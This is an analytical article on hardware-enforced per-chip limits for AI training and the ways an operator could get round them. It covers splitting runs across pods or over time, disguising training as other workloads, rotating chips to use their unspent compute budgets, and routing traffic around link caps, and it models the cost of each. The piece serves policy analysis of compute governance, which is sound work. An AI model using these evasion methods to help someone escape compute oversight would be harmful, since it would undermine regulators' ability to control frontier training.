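# Splitting or disguising AI training to stay under per-chip limits

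## What a chip can limit by itself, and what counts as a workaround

A per-chip limit is a rule on AI computation that a chip enforces by itself, using only what it can measure. The rule might cap how fast the chip calculates or how much data it exchanges with other chips. Researchers have proposed such limits to control the training of the most capable AI models without relying on developers' honesty or on inspectors in every data centre. The operator, who runs the chips and decides what work they do, may have a workaround, which is a way to arrange the work so that every chip stays within its limit but the chips together still train a model that the limit is meant to prevent.

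Regulators usually measure the size of a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single calculation. The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers developers who train with more than 10²⁶. Developers report these totals themselves, and Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means of checking them. A limit inside the chip would remove the need to trust these reports, but each chip carries out only a small fraction of a large run.

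### How thousands of chips train one model

The chips at issue are accelerators, which are processors built for neural network arithmetic, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPUs. A neural network is a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights), and training adjusts them. The chip runs a batch of data through the network to get a prediction, then works backwards to compute a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would reduce the error. It adjusts the weights and repeats the process with the next batch. For the transformer models behind today's chatbots, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (word fragment) of training data, or roughly 6 × parameters × tokens in total.

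Training a large AI model takes far more computation and memory than one chip can provide. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts the training of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so one H100 at full speed would need some 1,200 years, and Meta used 16,384 of them. The model also would not fit in one chip's memory, since at two bytes per parameter the weights alone fill 810 gigabytes and an H100 holds 80.

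Engineers divide the work in several ways, and large runs combine them. In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. Pipeline parallelism splits the model between layers, so one chip computes the first layers and passes its results to the next chip. The data moves through in small batches so that chips spend little time idle. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across several chips. These chips must combine their parts of a layer's output before the next layer can start, so this method places the heaviest demands on the links between chips.

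Data parallelism needs one more step, gradient synchronisation. Each copy of the model sees different data and so computes a different adjustment, or gradient. If each copy applied only its own gradient, the copies would become separate models, each with a fraction of the training. The copies therefore average their gradients, normally after every step, and all make the same change. Seferis and Fist (2026) point out in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that each exchange is about as large as the model, so training Llama 3.1-405B this way means exchanging hundreds of gigabytes thousands of times.

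This traffic is the main reason developers put their chips in one place. Links between servers in a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits per second or more, thousands of times the speed of a home internet connection. Rahman adds smaller reasons, such as having maintenance staff on one site and losing less work when hardware fails. A pod is a group of chips that share fast links but have only slower links to other groups. Other methods let pods train alone for many steps and synchronise rarely. But Lidin and colleagues, who built one of the largest models trained that way, acknowledge in *Covenant-72B* (2026) that state-of-the-art training still mostly relies on thousands of tightly coupled chips communicating at every step.

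### Five things a chip could limit

Enforcing a limit requires a measurement and a mechanism that acts on it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" that sits beside the accelerator inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could monitor the accelerator's memory, instructions, network traffic, built-in performance counters and power use. These sources support five kinds of rule, each of which misses something the rule's author would want to know.

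Speed is the easiest to measure, since a chip has a clock and can count operations per second. US export controls already restrict sales of chips above certain performance thresholds, and Nvidia has sold deliberately slowed chips, such as the H20, to stay below them. A cap could also be adjustable. In one scheme from the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. But a slow chip cannot determine how many other slow chips are working on the same model, and the speed of a training run depends on all of them.

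One way to limit a chip's cumulative operations is "offline licensing", which Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Each chip receives a fixed number of operations and stops or slows when it has used them up, until an authority issues a new licence. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls for hard caps on computation for both training and running models, enforced partly in the chips. One metering design that Ansari reviews would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each counting down its own allowance, and would take up less than 1% of an H100's area.

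The meter doesn't show which models the operations were used for. They may have gone into one model or fifty, and weights loaded onto the chip may already have received 10²⁵ operations of training elsewhere. An H100 at full speed performs about 3 × 10²² operations in a year, so a run of 10²⁵ takes more than 300 chip-years however the operator arranges it. Any budget large enough for a year of ordinary work is therefore a tiny fraction of a frontier run, meaning one at the scale of the most capable models of the day, which makes the problem worse. Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that an operator could split a large run into pieces that each stay under the cap.

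Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) propose a repair in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Each secure processor would attach a "receipt" to its results, recording how much computation went into them. The next processor would add its own work to the count, so the total would trace back to the random numbers from which training began. This is not strictly a per-chip limit, because each chip relies on records from others. Petrie and colleagues also name an open problem: an operator might disguise earlier computation as training data, which carries no receipt.

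Communication limits cap the bandwidth between chips or the number of chips that may connect. A chip can count the bytes that pass through its ports and check the identity of the device at the other end, but it cannot monitor anything beyond that device. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, note that network cards and switches receive information only about devices directly connected to them, and that a server's main processor may lack information about the whole cluster. Data can travel on after the first hop, and a byte count does not distinguish a compressed gradient from a backup file.

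Limits on memory would restrict the size of the model a chip or pod can hold. Of the five limits, this is the least developed as a rule for chips. Rahman does recommend memory thresholds, but to decide which clusters an owner must register with a regulator. A processor with direct access to the accelerator's memory could read the weights stored there and, according to Petrie and Aarne, help check claims about the model's architecture. It would still be hard to distinguish a small model from a slice of a large one, and pipeline and tensor parallelism both split models into slices.

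The last kind of limit depends on the type of workload. For example, the chip would run a weather simulation at full speed but block the training of a large language model. Possible signals include the share of multiply-and-add instructions, steady use at peak capacity, patterns of traffic between chips and changes in power draw over time. These signals describe the arithmetic, but its purpose has to be inferred. Exemptions add to the problem. Petrie and colleagues would let a regulator sign trusted workloads to exempt them from the ordinary limits, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) extends the idea to common non-AI simulations. The exemption is narrow if the chip checks for the exact signed program, but if it only checks whether a workload resembles an exempt one, an operator could try to disguise training as that kind of workload.

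### The fixed set

The most discussed communication limit is the "fixed set", which Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed in a RAND working paper in January 2024. The manufacturer or a regulator authorises a specific group of chips to work together as a pod. Chips in the pod can use their fast links to each other freely, but their connection to anything outside is too slow for the constant synchronisation of ordinary training. As O'Gara and colleagues describe it, each chip would hold a list of its permitted partners and shut down if it detected a change. A hardware root of trust (a tamper-resistant component that verifies the rest of the chip) would protect the list. A looser version, the "adjustable cap", gives every chip a cryptographic identity and a maximum number of partners, which an authority can raise or lower later.

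One suggested limit for the narrow channel between a pod and the outside, which Ansari traces to a US Commerce Department request for comment, is less than 1 gigabyte per second. A 400-gigabit data-centre link carries fifty times as much. Petrie and colleagues would set the limit as an average over several days, so that an operator could load data quickly at the start of a job and collect results at the end but could not sustain heavy traffic in between. They would also cap the pod's combined speed, low enough that joining many pods for a forbidden run would be infeasible.

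The limit's effectiveness depends mostly on that last condition, which requires an estimate of how much training suffers when pods communicate slowly. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the pod size depends on modelling assumptions about that penalty. If researchers find ways to train well over slow links, a pod size that was safe becomes too large, and the chips cannot detect the change.

Failed chips also have to be replaced. Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days of training Llama 3.1-405B, about one per 50,000 chip-hours. At that rate, a pod of 256 chips would have a failure roughly every eight days. Somebody has to be able to authorise replacements without also making it possible to enlarge the pod, and O'Gara and colleagues list this among the unsolved questions.

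### How much of this exists

Manufacturers already sell chips with crude limits on speed and communication, built to run slower or with slower links. Nvidia made the A800 and H800 for China after the export controls of October 2022, mainly by cutting the bandwidth between chips to 400 gigabytes per second, from 600 in the A100 and 900 in the H100. Neither product distinguishes authorised partners from other chips, as a fixed set would. More elaborate limits exist only as separate components. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, link bandwidth and power. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, found much of the other necessary machinery in ordinary products, such as the hardware that stops an iPhone from installing unauthorised apps. These components lack resistance to an owner who wants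 to defeat them. Nvidia designed its counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a limit against a determined operator.

Ansari's taxonomy rates 20 mechanisms as currently deployable, near-term, "requires R&D" or speculative. Counting operations on the chip and switching chips off remotely both require R&D. Restricting bandwidth at the chip tightly enough to prevent large clusters is speculative, the lowest grade, which covers ideas with no clear route to implementation. Al Ramiah and colleagues list fixed sets as less than a year away, but that estimate covers changes to equipment around the chips, such as slower cables and physical separation between pods, which explains most of the difference from Ansari's rating. Ansari also rates limits in the surrounding infrastructure as near-term, and Al Ramiah and colleagues also expect bandwidth caps inside the chip to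 take several years of work. A facility-level limit may well be useful, but it requires someone to check the facility, which a per-chip limit would avoid.

Estimates of the delay vary with what they include. CNAS expected the engineering to take leading firms between 18 months and 4 years. Petrie and Aarne also count the time for new chips to replace old ones, and estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a rebuilding.tech proposal to make such features a condition of export, suggests staggered deadlines for the same reason. A prototype of the guarantee processor exists, but it measures the accelerator's power use from outside and is still far from a sealed meter on the chip.

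### Splitting, disguising and plain cheating

Banks must report large cash transactions, and some customers avoid this by breaking a large sum into deposits, each below the reporting threshold. Financial regulators call this structuring. Seferis and Fist apply the idea to AI. They define compute structuring as splitting or altering AI work to avoid a rule that depends on the work's size or type, and they distinguish three forms.

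- Sequential work divides a run in time. One job trains the model part of the way, a second job picks up the half-trained weights, and each job stays below the threshold.
- Disaggregated work divides it in space. Separate groups of chips train copies of the model at the same time and share updates periodically.
- Masked work changes the appearance of the run, so that it resembles the deployment of a finished model or a scientific simulation.

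Seferis and Fist consider the sequential form the most straightforward because it changes the logistics but hardly changes the technical work. They conclude that detection is probably feasible in cloud computing, where the threshold applies to a customer's job and the provider can compare jobs across accounts. This conclusion does not apply to a chip acting alone, because the chip cannot make that comparison.

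A workaround in this sense leaves every chip working as its designer intended. It differs from tampering, smuggling and under-reporting, which are other ways of defeating a rule. Tampering alters the chip, for example by corrupting its root of trust. Smuggling changes who has the chip. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites estimates that more than a million downgraded Nvidia chips have reached China through grey markets, and each may have kept to its reduced performance. Under-reporting is a false statement about what the chips did. These problems need different remedies. The location checks in the Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, could expose a smuggled chip but would not show that a lawful owner had split a training run across several pods.

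Some cases are close to the boundary between tampering and a workaround. An operator might remove the limits from a few chips in otherwise compliant pods and use those chips to carry averaged gradients between pods. O'Gara and colleagues worry about this arrangement because the operator would need to compromise only a handful of devices. It counts as tampering because some chips break their limit, even though most of the work resembles a workaround. If a rule caps only the direct links between chips, an operator could send the data through each server's main processor instead. This is a workaround because it follows the rule as written, and a rule that counted all traffic leaving the chip would prevent it.

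Some cases are harder to classify because developers have an ordinary reason to train across several sites: no single place can supply enough electricity. Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov, whose work Rahman summarises, sketched a system of 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in all. A company might build something similar because power is short, in a country where a fixed-set rule is meant to keep runs below a certain size. Every pod would comply, but the whole run would exceed that size. This would not be compute structuring, because the company did not divide the work to avoid the rule. It would still be a workaround, because the limit would have failed at its purpose. When judging a proposed limit, it is more useful to ask whether the limit fails at its purpose than whether the developer meant to avoid it, because a chip cannot measure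 intent and the methods developers perfect to cope with power shortages will work equally well for an evader.

By the same test, other projects that look suspicious are not workarounds. *Covenant-72B* trained its 72-billion-parameter model over the internet so that anyone with suitable hardware could take part. No per-chip limit applied, so there was nothing to work around. The training took 4.8 × 10²³ operations, which would have been permitted even under the strictest proposal Rahman examines, which would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and monitor smaller runs. Whether an arrangement is a workaround therefore depends on the purpose of the limit. If a proposal doesn't specify the size or kind of run it is meant to prevent, nobody can tell whether it has worked.

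The table sets each kind of limit against the response it invites from an operator who keeps every chip within the rules.

| Limit on | What the chip cannot determine | Workaround it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | How many other chips serve the same model | Using more chips at the permitted speed |
| Cumulative operations | Which model the operations served, and how much work went into it earlier | Spreading the run over more chips, or passing half-trained weights to chips with unspent budgets |
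| Communication | Where data goes after the first hop, and what it encodes | Training in separate pods that synchronise rarely over slow links |
| Memory | Whether the stored weights are a whole model or a slice | Dividing the model among more chips, or reshaping it to fit |
| Type of workload | What the arithmetic is for | Masking the training as other work, or diluting it with other computation |

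## How to measure what a workaround costs

The cost multiple of a workaround is the cost of a run that uses it divided by the cost of an ordinary run that produces an equally good model. Published estimates are hard to compare because they count different losses. Chips may lose throughput while they wait for data. Even when chips are busy, each operation may improve the model less than in an ordinary run. The limit may force the operator to train a model of the wrong size for the computation available. The run may also finish so late that the model has lost much of its value.

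A chip running at about 40% of an H100's peak speed at 16-bit precision delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. An ordinary run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, therefore needs about 29,000 such chips for 100 days. A workaround with a cost multiple of 3 triples the chip-time, so the run would need 87,000 chips for 100 days or 29,000 chips for 300 days. Because the operator can partly substitute extra hardware for extra time, a limit that seems to cause only delay may just lead the operator to buy more chips.

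### Busy chips can still waste work

Engineers measure throughput losses as utilisation, the share of time that chips spend computing. In the *Covenant-72B* run, each pod computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates, a utilisation of 94.5%. Utilisation was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier 10-billion-parameter model also trained over the internet. At Covenant-72B's utilisation, the 100-day run would take about 106 days.

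A training run can have high utilisation and still improve the model less per operation than usual. In low-communication training, pods work alone for many steps at a time, so their copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) explains that this drift makes the average of the pods' changes a worse approximation of the update that constant synchronisation would have produced. After the same number of operations, the model tends to have a higher loss, meaning a larger average error in predicting unseen text.

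The best measurements of this effect come from Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*. They tested DiLoCo, a low-communication training method from Google DeepMind, using one, two, four and eight copies of models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters. With eight copies, the loss was 3.1% higher than in ordinary training at 90 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion.

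Loss falls very slowly as computation grows, so these small percentages correspond to much larger differences in computation. On the curve that Charles and colleagues fitted to ordinary training, lowering loss by 1% takes about 23% more computation. By that conversion, at 90 million parameters the eight-copy runs used nearly twice as much computation as an ordinary run that reached the same loss, and at 2.4 billion they used about 25% more.

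At 2.4 billion parameters and above, DiLoCo with two copies reached a slightly lower loss than ordinary training, so using two copies carried no penalty on this measure. However, DiLoCo with a single copy, which saves no communication, also reached a slightly lower loss. Part of the method's good result therefore comes from an extra optimisation step. If an ordinary run used that step too, the apparent advantage of two copies would disappear.

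Throughput and learning can also move in opposite directions. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, simulated hardware failures in a system of 2.4 million chips. Going from one copy of the model to 16 raised the share of time spent on useful steps from 40% to 86%, because a failed chip interrupted only its own copy. Splitting the run therefore looks more efficient than ordinary training if only throughput is measured, but the results of Charles and colleagues suggest that many copies learn less per operation. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports a similar trade-off, in which synchronising the copies only partially keeps chips busier but can make training less stable.

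### Rahman's efficiency model

Rahman combines these losses in a model that converts a distributed run into the ordinary run it is worth. The starting point is C_throughput, the number of operations that the chips actually perform on training. Time spent waiting has already reduced this number. Two multiplications follow:

C_local = C_throughput × η

C_quality = C_local × χ

The factor η (eta) lies between 0 and 1 and accounts for lost learning. Rahman calls it an "inefficiency factor", but higher values are better. At η = 0.4, a run is equivalent to an ordinary run with 40% as many operations. The factor χ (chi) accounts for a poor choice of model size. C_quality is therefore the effective compute, the number of operations a well-planned ordinary run would need to produce an equally good model.

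η is itself a product of four penalties:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

Synchronising rarely reduces training efficiency by a factor of η_H = 1 − α log₁₀(H), where H is the number of steps each copy of the model takes between synchronisations and α sets how quickly efficiency falls as H grows. Rahman estimates α at about 0.05 for a model of 250 billion parameters. With 50 local steps, log₁₀(50) is about 1.7, so η_H = 1 − 0.05 × 1.7, or about 0.91. If this were the only loss, the 100-day run would need about 32,000 chips instead of 29,000. Because of the logarithm, taking ten times as many local steps would lower η_H by only another 0.05.

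Compression has an even smaller effect. Operators can compress the updates that pods exchange, which makes the updates slightly inaccurate. Rahman sets η_comp at 0.99 for roughly 150-fold compression, based on the results of *Covenant-72B*.

The largest loss usually comes from η_rep, the penalty for combining many copies. Copies trained on different data can move towards different solutions, and the average of two good solutions may be worse than either. In the runs that Rahman models, η_rep ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15.

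The last factor, η_act, is 1 unless the operator splits one copy of the model between pods. With such a split, the pods must pass each other the intermediate results of the calculation (activations), and compressing these also introduces errors. Under cautious assumptions, η_act falls to about 0.56 for a model split into eight parts.

Multiplying the four factors treats them as independent. This is a simplification, since the harm from having many copies probably depends on how long each one trains alone.

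### A model too small for its compute

Any given amount of computation has a best balance between model size and training data. The usual rule, from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla, is about 20 tokens per parameter. Under this rule, a run of 10²⁶ operations would train a model of about 900 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. If the operator's pods lack the memory for such a model, they can train a smaller one on more data, but the extra data brings diminishing returns. The factor χ measures this loss.

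Two of Rahman's modelled runs show why η and χ need separate figures. In the first, with a target of 10²⁵ operations, η is 0.37 and χ is 0.63. In the second, with a target of 10²⁶, the operator splits each copy of the model between two pods. This run has a slightly better η of 0.39, but χ falls to 0.21 because the model has only 180 billion parameters and is trained on 51 times the ideal amount of data for its size.

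The size of the larger run can therefore be measured in three ways. The chips perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, C_local is 10²⁶, and the finished model is only as good as one from an ordinary run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 counts operations performed, so the run is above its threshold. A regulator concerned about what the model can do should use the 2.1 × 10²⁵ figure.

If all chips cost the same and stay equally busy, the cost multiple is 1/(η × χ), which is about 4.3 for the smaller run and 12 for the larger. Rahman's summary figure, that distributed training over a household-speed connection costs about three times as much, includes η but not χ.

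χ can overstate the penalty because developers often choose to train a small model on extra data, since a small model takes less compute to use. Rahman accepts this for moderate cases. But 51 times the ideal amount goes beyond moderate, and that much data may not exist. At six operations per parameter per token, the larger run would process more than 200 trillion tokens, against about 15 trillion for Llama 3.1-405B. Rahman assumes that the operator never runs out of fresh data, but in practice the operator would have to repeat some, and repeated data improves a model less.

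### Why delay is a cost

A late model loses value because competitors keep improving theirs. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, a report from the research institute Epoch AI, used this to estimate how long a run can sensibly last. They imagined a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting early gives the chips more time to work, while starting late lets the developer buy better chips. If performance per dollar grows exponentially at a rate g_H, the developer gets the most computation from a run that lasts 1/g_H years. Better training methods and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, so their rates add to the first:

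T = 1/(g_H + g_S + g_I)

T is the longest sensible run in years, and the three rates are for hardware, software and investment. (The H in g_H stands for hardware, not local steps.) Each rate is the natural logarithm of a yearly growth factor. Rahman uses recent factors of 1.37 for hardware, 3 for software and 3.5 for investment. Their logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to about 2.67, so T is 0.375 years, or 4.5 months.

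Rahman then considers an international agreement that slows progress to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for investment. The rates now add up to only 0.49, and T rises to 740 days, about two years. By running for longer, the operator of the 29,000 chips could then absorb a cost multiple of 7.4 without buying more chips, compared with only about 1.4 at recent rates of progress. Rahman's estimates of hardware cost assume the full 740 days, so an evader who wanted the same model in 100 days would need more than seven times as many chips.

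A more successful agreement would extend the limit further. If it stopped software progress altogether and the other two rates stayed at their slowed values, the formula would give more than 11 years. But a longer secret run also gives whistleblowers and inspectors more time to expose it. Rahman expects this to push evaders towards shorter runs, but finds that even six-month runs could exceed the proposed thresholds.

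The inputs to the formula are uncertain, especially the rate of software progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) estimates that rate at about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. T is then between about two and five months, assuming the same investment growth and the hardware growth of 1.49 times a year from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The investment term is also questionable, because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. Epoch AI left it out of a later estimate and got 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2.

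Developers do not seem to plan their runs this way. *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, a study from a 2023 mentorship programme with Epoch, examined 95 past runs. The longest took six months, which exceeded only the strictest of the limits Epoch had derived. But the average run used a chip model about two and a half years old, and people associated with EleutherAI, a group that develops open-source models, said they and other researchers gave little thought to waiting for better hardware. The formula is more useful as a rough ceiling than as a prediction, and an operator who cares little about competitors could exceed it.

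Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months, and they count a limit as "effectively safe" if it forces the run to take three years or more. They argue that by then the state of the art will have moved on and regulators will have had time to react. For the 29,000 chips, three years corresponds to a cost multiple of about 11, but only if the operator cannot get more chips. A three-year standard therefore requires some control over the total supply of chips.

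The standard also depends on how fast everyone else advances. At the recent rates of hardware and software progress given above, a dollar spent on training would go about 70 times as far after three years. At Rahman's slowed rates it would go only four times as far, so a model that arrived three years late could still be close to the frontier. If the limit is meant to prevent a particular dangerous ability, a late model with that ability is still dangerous, although society has had longer to prepare.

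### Which figures are measurements

Researchers have measured some of these quantities directly, but only in runs far smaller than 10²⁶ operations.

| Quantity | Evidence behind it | Gap to a frontier run |
|---|---|---|
| Time lost to communication | Measured on a 72-billion-parameter model with up to 20 pods | Simulated for larger models and more pods |
| η_H, η_rep and η_act | Fitted to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies | Models 10 to 300 times larger, and up to 250 times as many copies |
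| η_comp | Estimated from one run of 4.8 × 10²³ operations | About 200 times more computation |
| χ | Fitted to ordinary runs of up to 280 billion parameters and 6 × 10²³ operations | About 170 times more computation |
| T | Calculated from past growth rates, or from assumed rates under an agreement | No run has tested the two-year figure |

Even short extrapolations can fail. The curves that Charles and colleagues fitted to their smaller models implied that DiLoCo with four copies would overtake ordinary training at a few billion parameters. But when they trained a 10-billion-parameter model this way, its loss was still 0.29% higher than the ordinary run's. They also found that synchronising after every step gave the worst results of any interval they tried, whereas Rahman's formula gives that case no penalty. The comparison is inexact, because DiLoCo still applies its extra optimisation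 step when it synchronises after every step, but the mismatch shows how rough the formula is.

The compression figure has a different weakness. Nobody trained a version of *Covenant-72B* without compression on the same data, and its developers acknowledge that their comparisons with other models are not fully controlled, so a small loss of quality from compression could have gone unnoticed.

Rahman describes most of the extrapolations as pessimistic about the evader's performance, except for the assumptions of unlimited data, a long training time and pods that all finish each round together. The error in χ could be in either direction. Rahman considers the finding that distributed runs can pass the proposed thresholds robust, but the exact values above 10²⁶ operations substantially uncertain. At that scale, a calculated multiple of 12 is good evidence that the workaround is expensive, but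 weak evidence that it costs 12 times as much rather than 6 or 25.

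## Using more chips, each within its limit

A speed cap limits each chip to a fraction f of its normal speed. To train the same model, the operator needs 1/f times as many chips, 1/f times as long, or a smaller increase in both. At f = 0.5, the run of 10²⁶ operations that takes 29,000 uncapped chips 100 days would take 58,000 capped chips 100 days, or 29,000 capped chips 200 days. With 41,000 capped chips, it would take about 141 days. At a cap of 1%, the level in RAND's scheme for chips with expired licences, a 100-day run would take 2.9 million chips.

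The cost multiple equals 1/f only if a capped chip costs as much as an uncapped one and works as well in a larger group. In practice, some costs grow faster than the number of chips and others grow more slowly.

### What the extra chips cost

Chips make up about half the price of a cluster. Rahman multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 to cover the servers around them, then by 1.23 to cover the network between servers. At $25,000 per H100, the 29,000 chips cost about $0.7 billion alone and $1.5 billion with servers and networking. A cluster of 58,000 would cost $2.9 billion. The increase would be smaller if the manufacturer charged less for slower chips or fitted more of them into each server.

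Failures become more frequent as a cluster grows. At the rate Meta recorded for Llama 3.1-405B, a cluster of 29,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 1.7 hours, and a cluster of 58,000 has one every 52 minutes. If each failure stopped the whole run for ten minutes, the smaller cluster would lose about a tenth of its time and the larger one nearly a fifth. The difference would raise the cost multiple from 2 to about 2.2. Training methods that let the rest of the cluster continue after a failure would avoid most of that loss.

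Power use also rises, because a chip at half speed still runs its memory and links, so it uses more than half its normal power. The operator can put the 58,000 chips to other work after the run, so the cost of the model need not include their full price. But every later job also needs twice as many chips as before, as do the jobs of other customers who never intended to train a large model.

### When larger batches teach less

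Engineers can add chips to a training run by giving each chip a smaller share of each batch of data. The model learns exactly as before, because each update to its weights still uses the same data. But eventually the shares become too small to keep the chips busy, and the operator has to use larger batches.

Larger batches have diminishing returns. The gradient from one batch is a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data, and averaging over more data reduces the noise. Once the estimate is accurate, further data barely improves it. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a formula for this effect:

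progress per step = maximum progress × B/(B + B_noise)

B is the number of tokens in the batch. B_noise, the noise scale, is the batch size at which a step makes half the progress it would make with a perfect gradient. In this theory it is also the critical batch size, roughly the point beyond which adding more data to each step brings little further benefit.

Suppose B and B_noise are both 4 million tokens. Each step then makes 4/(4 + 4) = 50% of the maximum progress. Doubling the batch raises this to 8/(8 + 4) = 67%, so each step makes a third more progress but takes twice the computation. The run therefore needs 25% fewer steps but 50% more operations. If the operator with half-speed chips had to double the batch this way, the cost multiple would rise from 2 to 3, and a 100-day run would need 87,000 chips. If the batch had started at 1 million tokens instead, doubling it would have added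 only 20% to the operations.

McCandlish and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation rests on unrealistic assumptions, but across eight tasks, from image recognition to the video game Dota 2, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. More recent work on language models suggests that useful batches can be larger than the noise scale implies. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI measured the critical batch size directly in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) and found that it grows during training. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, they trained a model of 1 billion parameters to a slightly lower loss with 43% fewer steps. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that a common simplified version of the noise scale can underestimate the measured critical size by orders of magnitude.

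Frontier runs can probably add more chips than smaller runs can before learning becomes much less efficient. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that the critical batch size depends mainly on the amount of training data and little on model size. Frontier runs use far more data than those experiments did, so doubling the number of chips may reduce learning efficiency only slightly. The exact loss for a run of 10²⁶ operations can't be determined from models this small.

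### Keeping more chips supplied with data

Chips also have to receive data fast enough to stay busy. As an operator divides a model among more chips, each chip does less arithmetic for every byte it moves. In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled three-month runs on H100s and found that utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain once a run exceeds about 2 × 10²⁸ operations. A run of that size would take nearly 6 million chips at the utilisation assumed in the 29,000-chip example. A run of 10²⁶ operations on 58,000 half-speed chips is far below that threshold.

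For the V100, an older and weaker Nvidia chip, the point comes earlier, at 3 × 10²⁷ operations. But the V100 has slower links and memory as well as slower arithmetic, whereas a speed cap slows only the arithmetic, so this result doesn't show that large groups of capped chips are inefficient. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula for runs limited by bandwidth, halving a chip's speed without changing its links or memory makes the largest efficient run 16 times larger, because a slower chip spends less of its time waiting for data. A cap on speed alone should therefore have a cost multiple close to 1/f, apart from failures and power.

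A three-month run also has an absolute limit of about 2 × 10³¹ operations, because the layers of a model and the steps of a run must happen in order, and each takes a minimum time that extra chips cannot shorten. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that small errors in their inputs shift all these estimates considerably. For example, if the critical batch size grows as fast as the Chinese developer DeepSeek has reported, utilisation on H100s would stay high up to 3 × 10³³ operations, instead of 2 × 10²⁸. They consider this optimistic, but even their more cautious estimate is 200 times larger than the example run.

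### A cap on total work

An operator under a speed cap can use more time instead of more chips. Extra time doesn't help under a cumulative cap unless the authority renews the chips' budgets during the run, so the operator is limited by how many chips still have unused budget.

Suppose the budget covers a quarter of the work that each of the 29,000 chips would do in the 100-day run. The operator then needs 116,000 chips. All of them could work at once and finish in about 25 days, which might require larger batches. Or the operator could rotate the chips, with 29,000 working at a time and each set passing the partly trained model to the next. The run would still take 100 days, and it would not need a larger batch or network than an ordinary run. Rotation would not help under a speed cap, because leaving a chip idle does not let it run faster later.

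Transferring the model to the next set of chips takes little time. The transfer includes the weights and the running averages that the training method keeps for each weight. These typically take up about 14 bytes per parameter, or 12.6 terabytes for a model of 900 billion parameters. One 400-gigabit link could carry this in about four minutes, and a connection of 1 gigabyte per second would take three and a half hours. At the slower rate, three handovers would add less than half a day to the 100-day run. These are calculated transfer times, and preparing a new site would take longer. But developers already save and reload the same data to recover from failures, so the procedure is routine.

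The larger cost of rotation comes from idle hardware. At any time, three quarters of the 116,000 chips are waiting for their turn or have used up their budgets. The waiting chips can't do other work without using up budget that the run needs. An operator who buys all these chips for one run therefore spends about four times the normal amount on hardware. A company that already owns a large fleet for serving customers pays less, because it can divert part of many chips' budgets to the run and give up some of its other business.

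Two kinds of record could prevent this. The receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose would keep a half-trained model from counting as new when it moves to another set of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which data centres register their chips' work and show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. The example run uses about 70 million chip-hours, only 3% of what a fleet of a million H100s provides in 100 days, so an inspector would have to account for more than 97% of the fleet's time to rule it out.

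### Export controls as a real test

US export controls on China have tested caps on individual chips for several years. The H800 had reduced bandwidth, while the H20, which Nvidia designed after the US tightened its rules in October 2023, had a much lower computing speed. The H20 performs about 148 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, compared with about 990 trillion for the H100, so f is about 0.15. Matching the 29,000 chips in the example would take almost 200,000 H20s. Nvidia did not slow the H20's memory or its links to other chips, which makes it easier to use in large groups.

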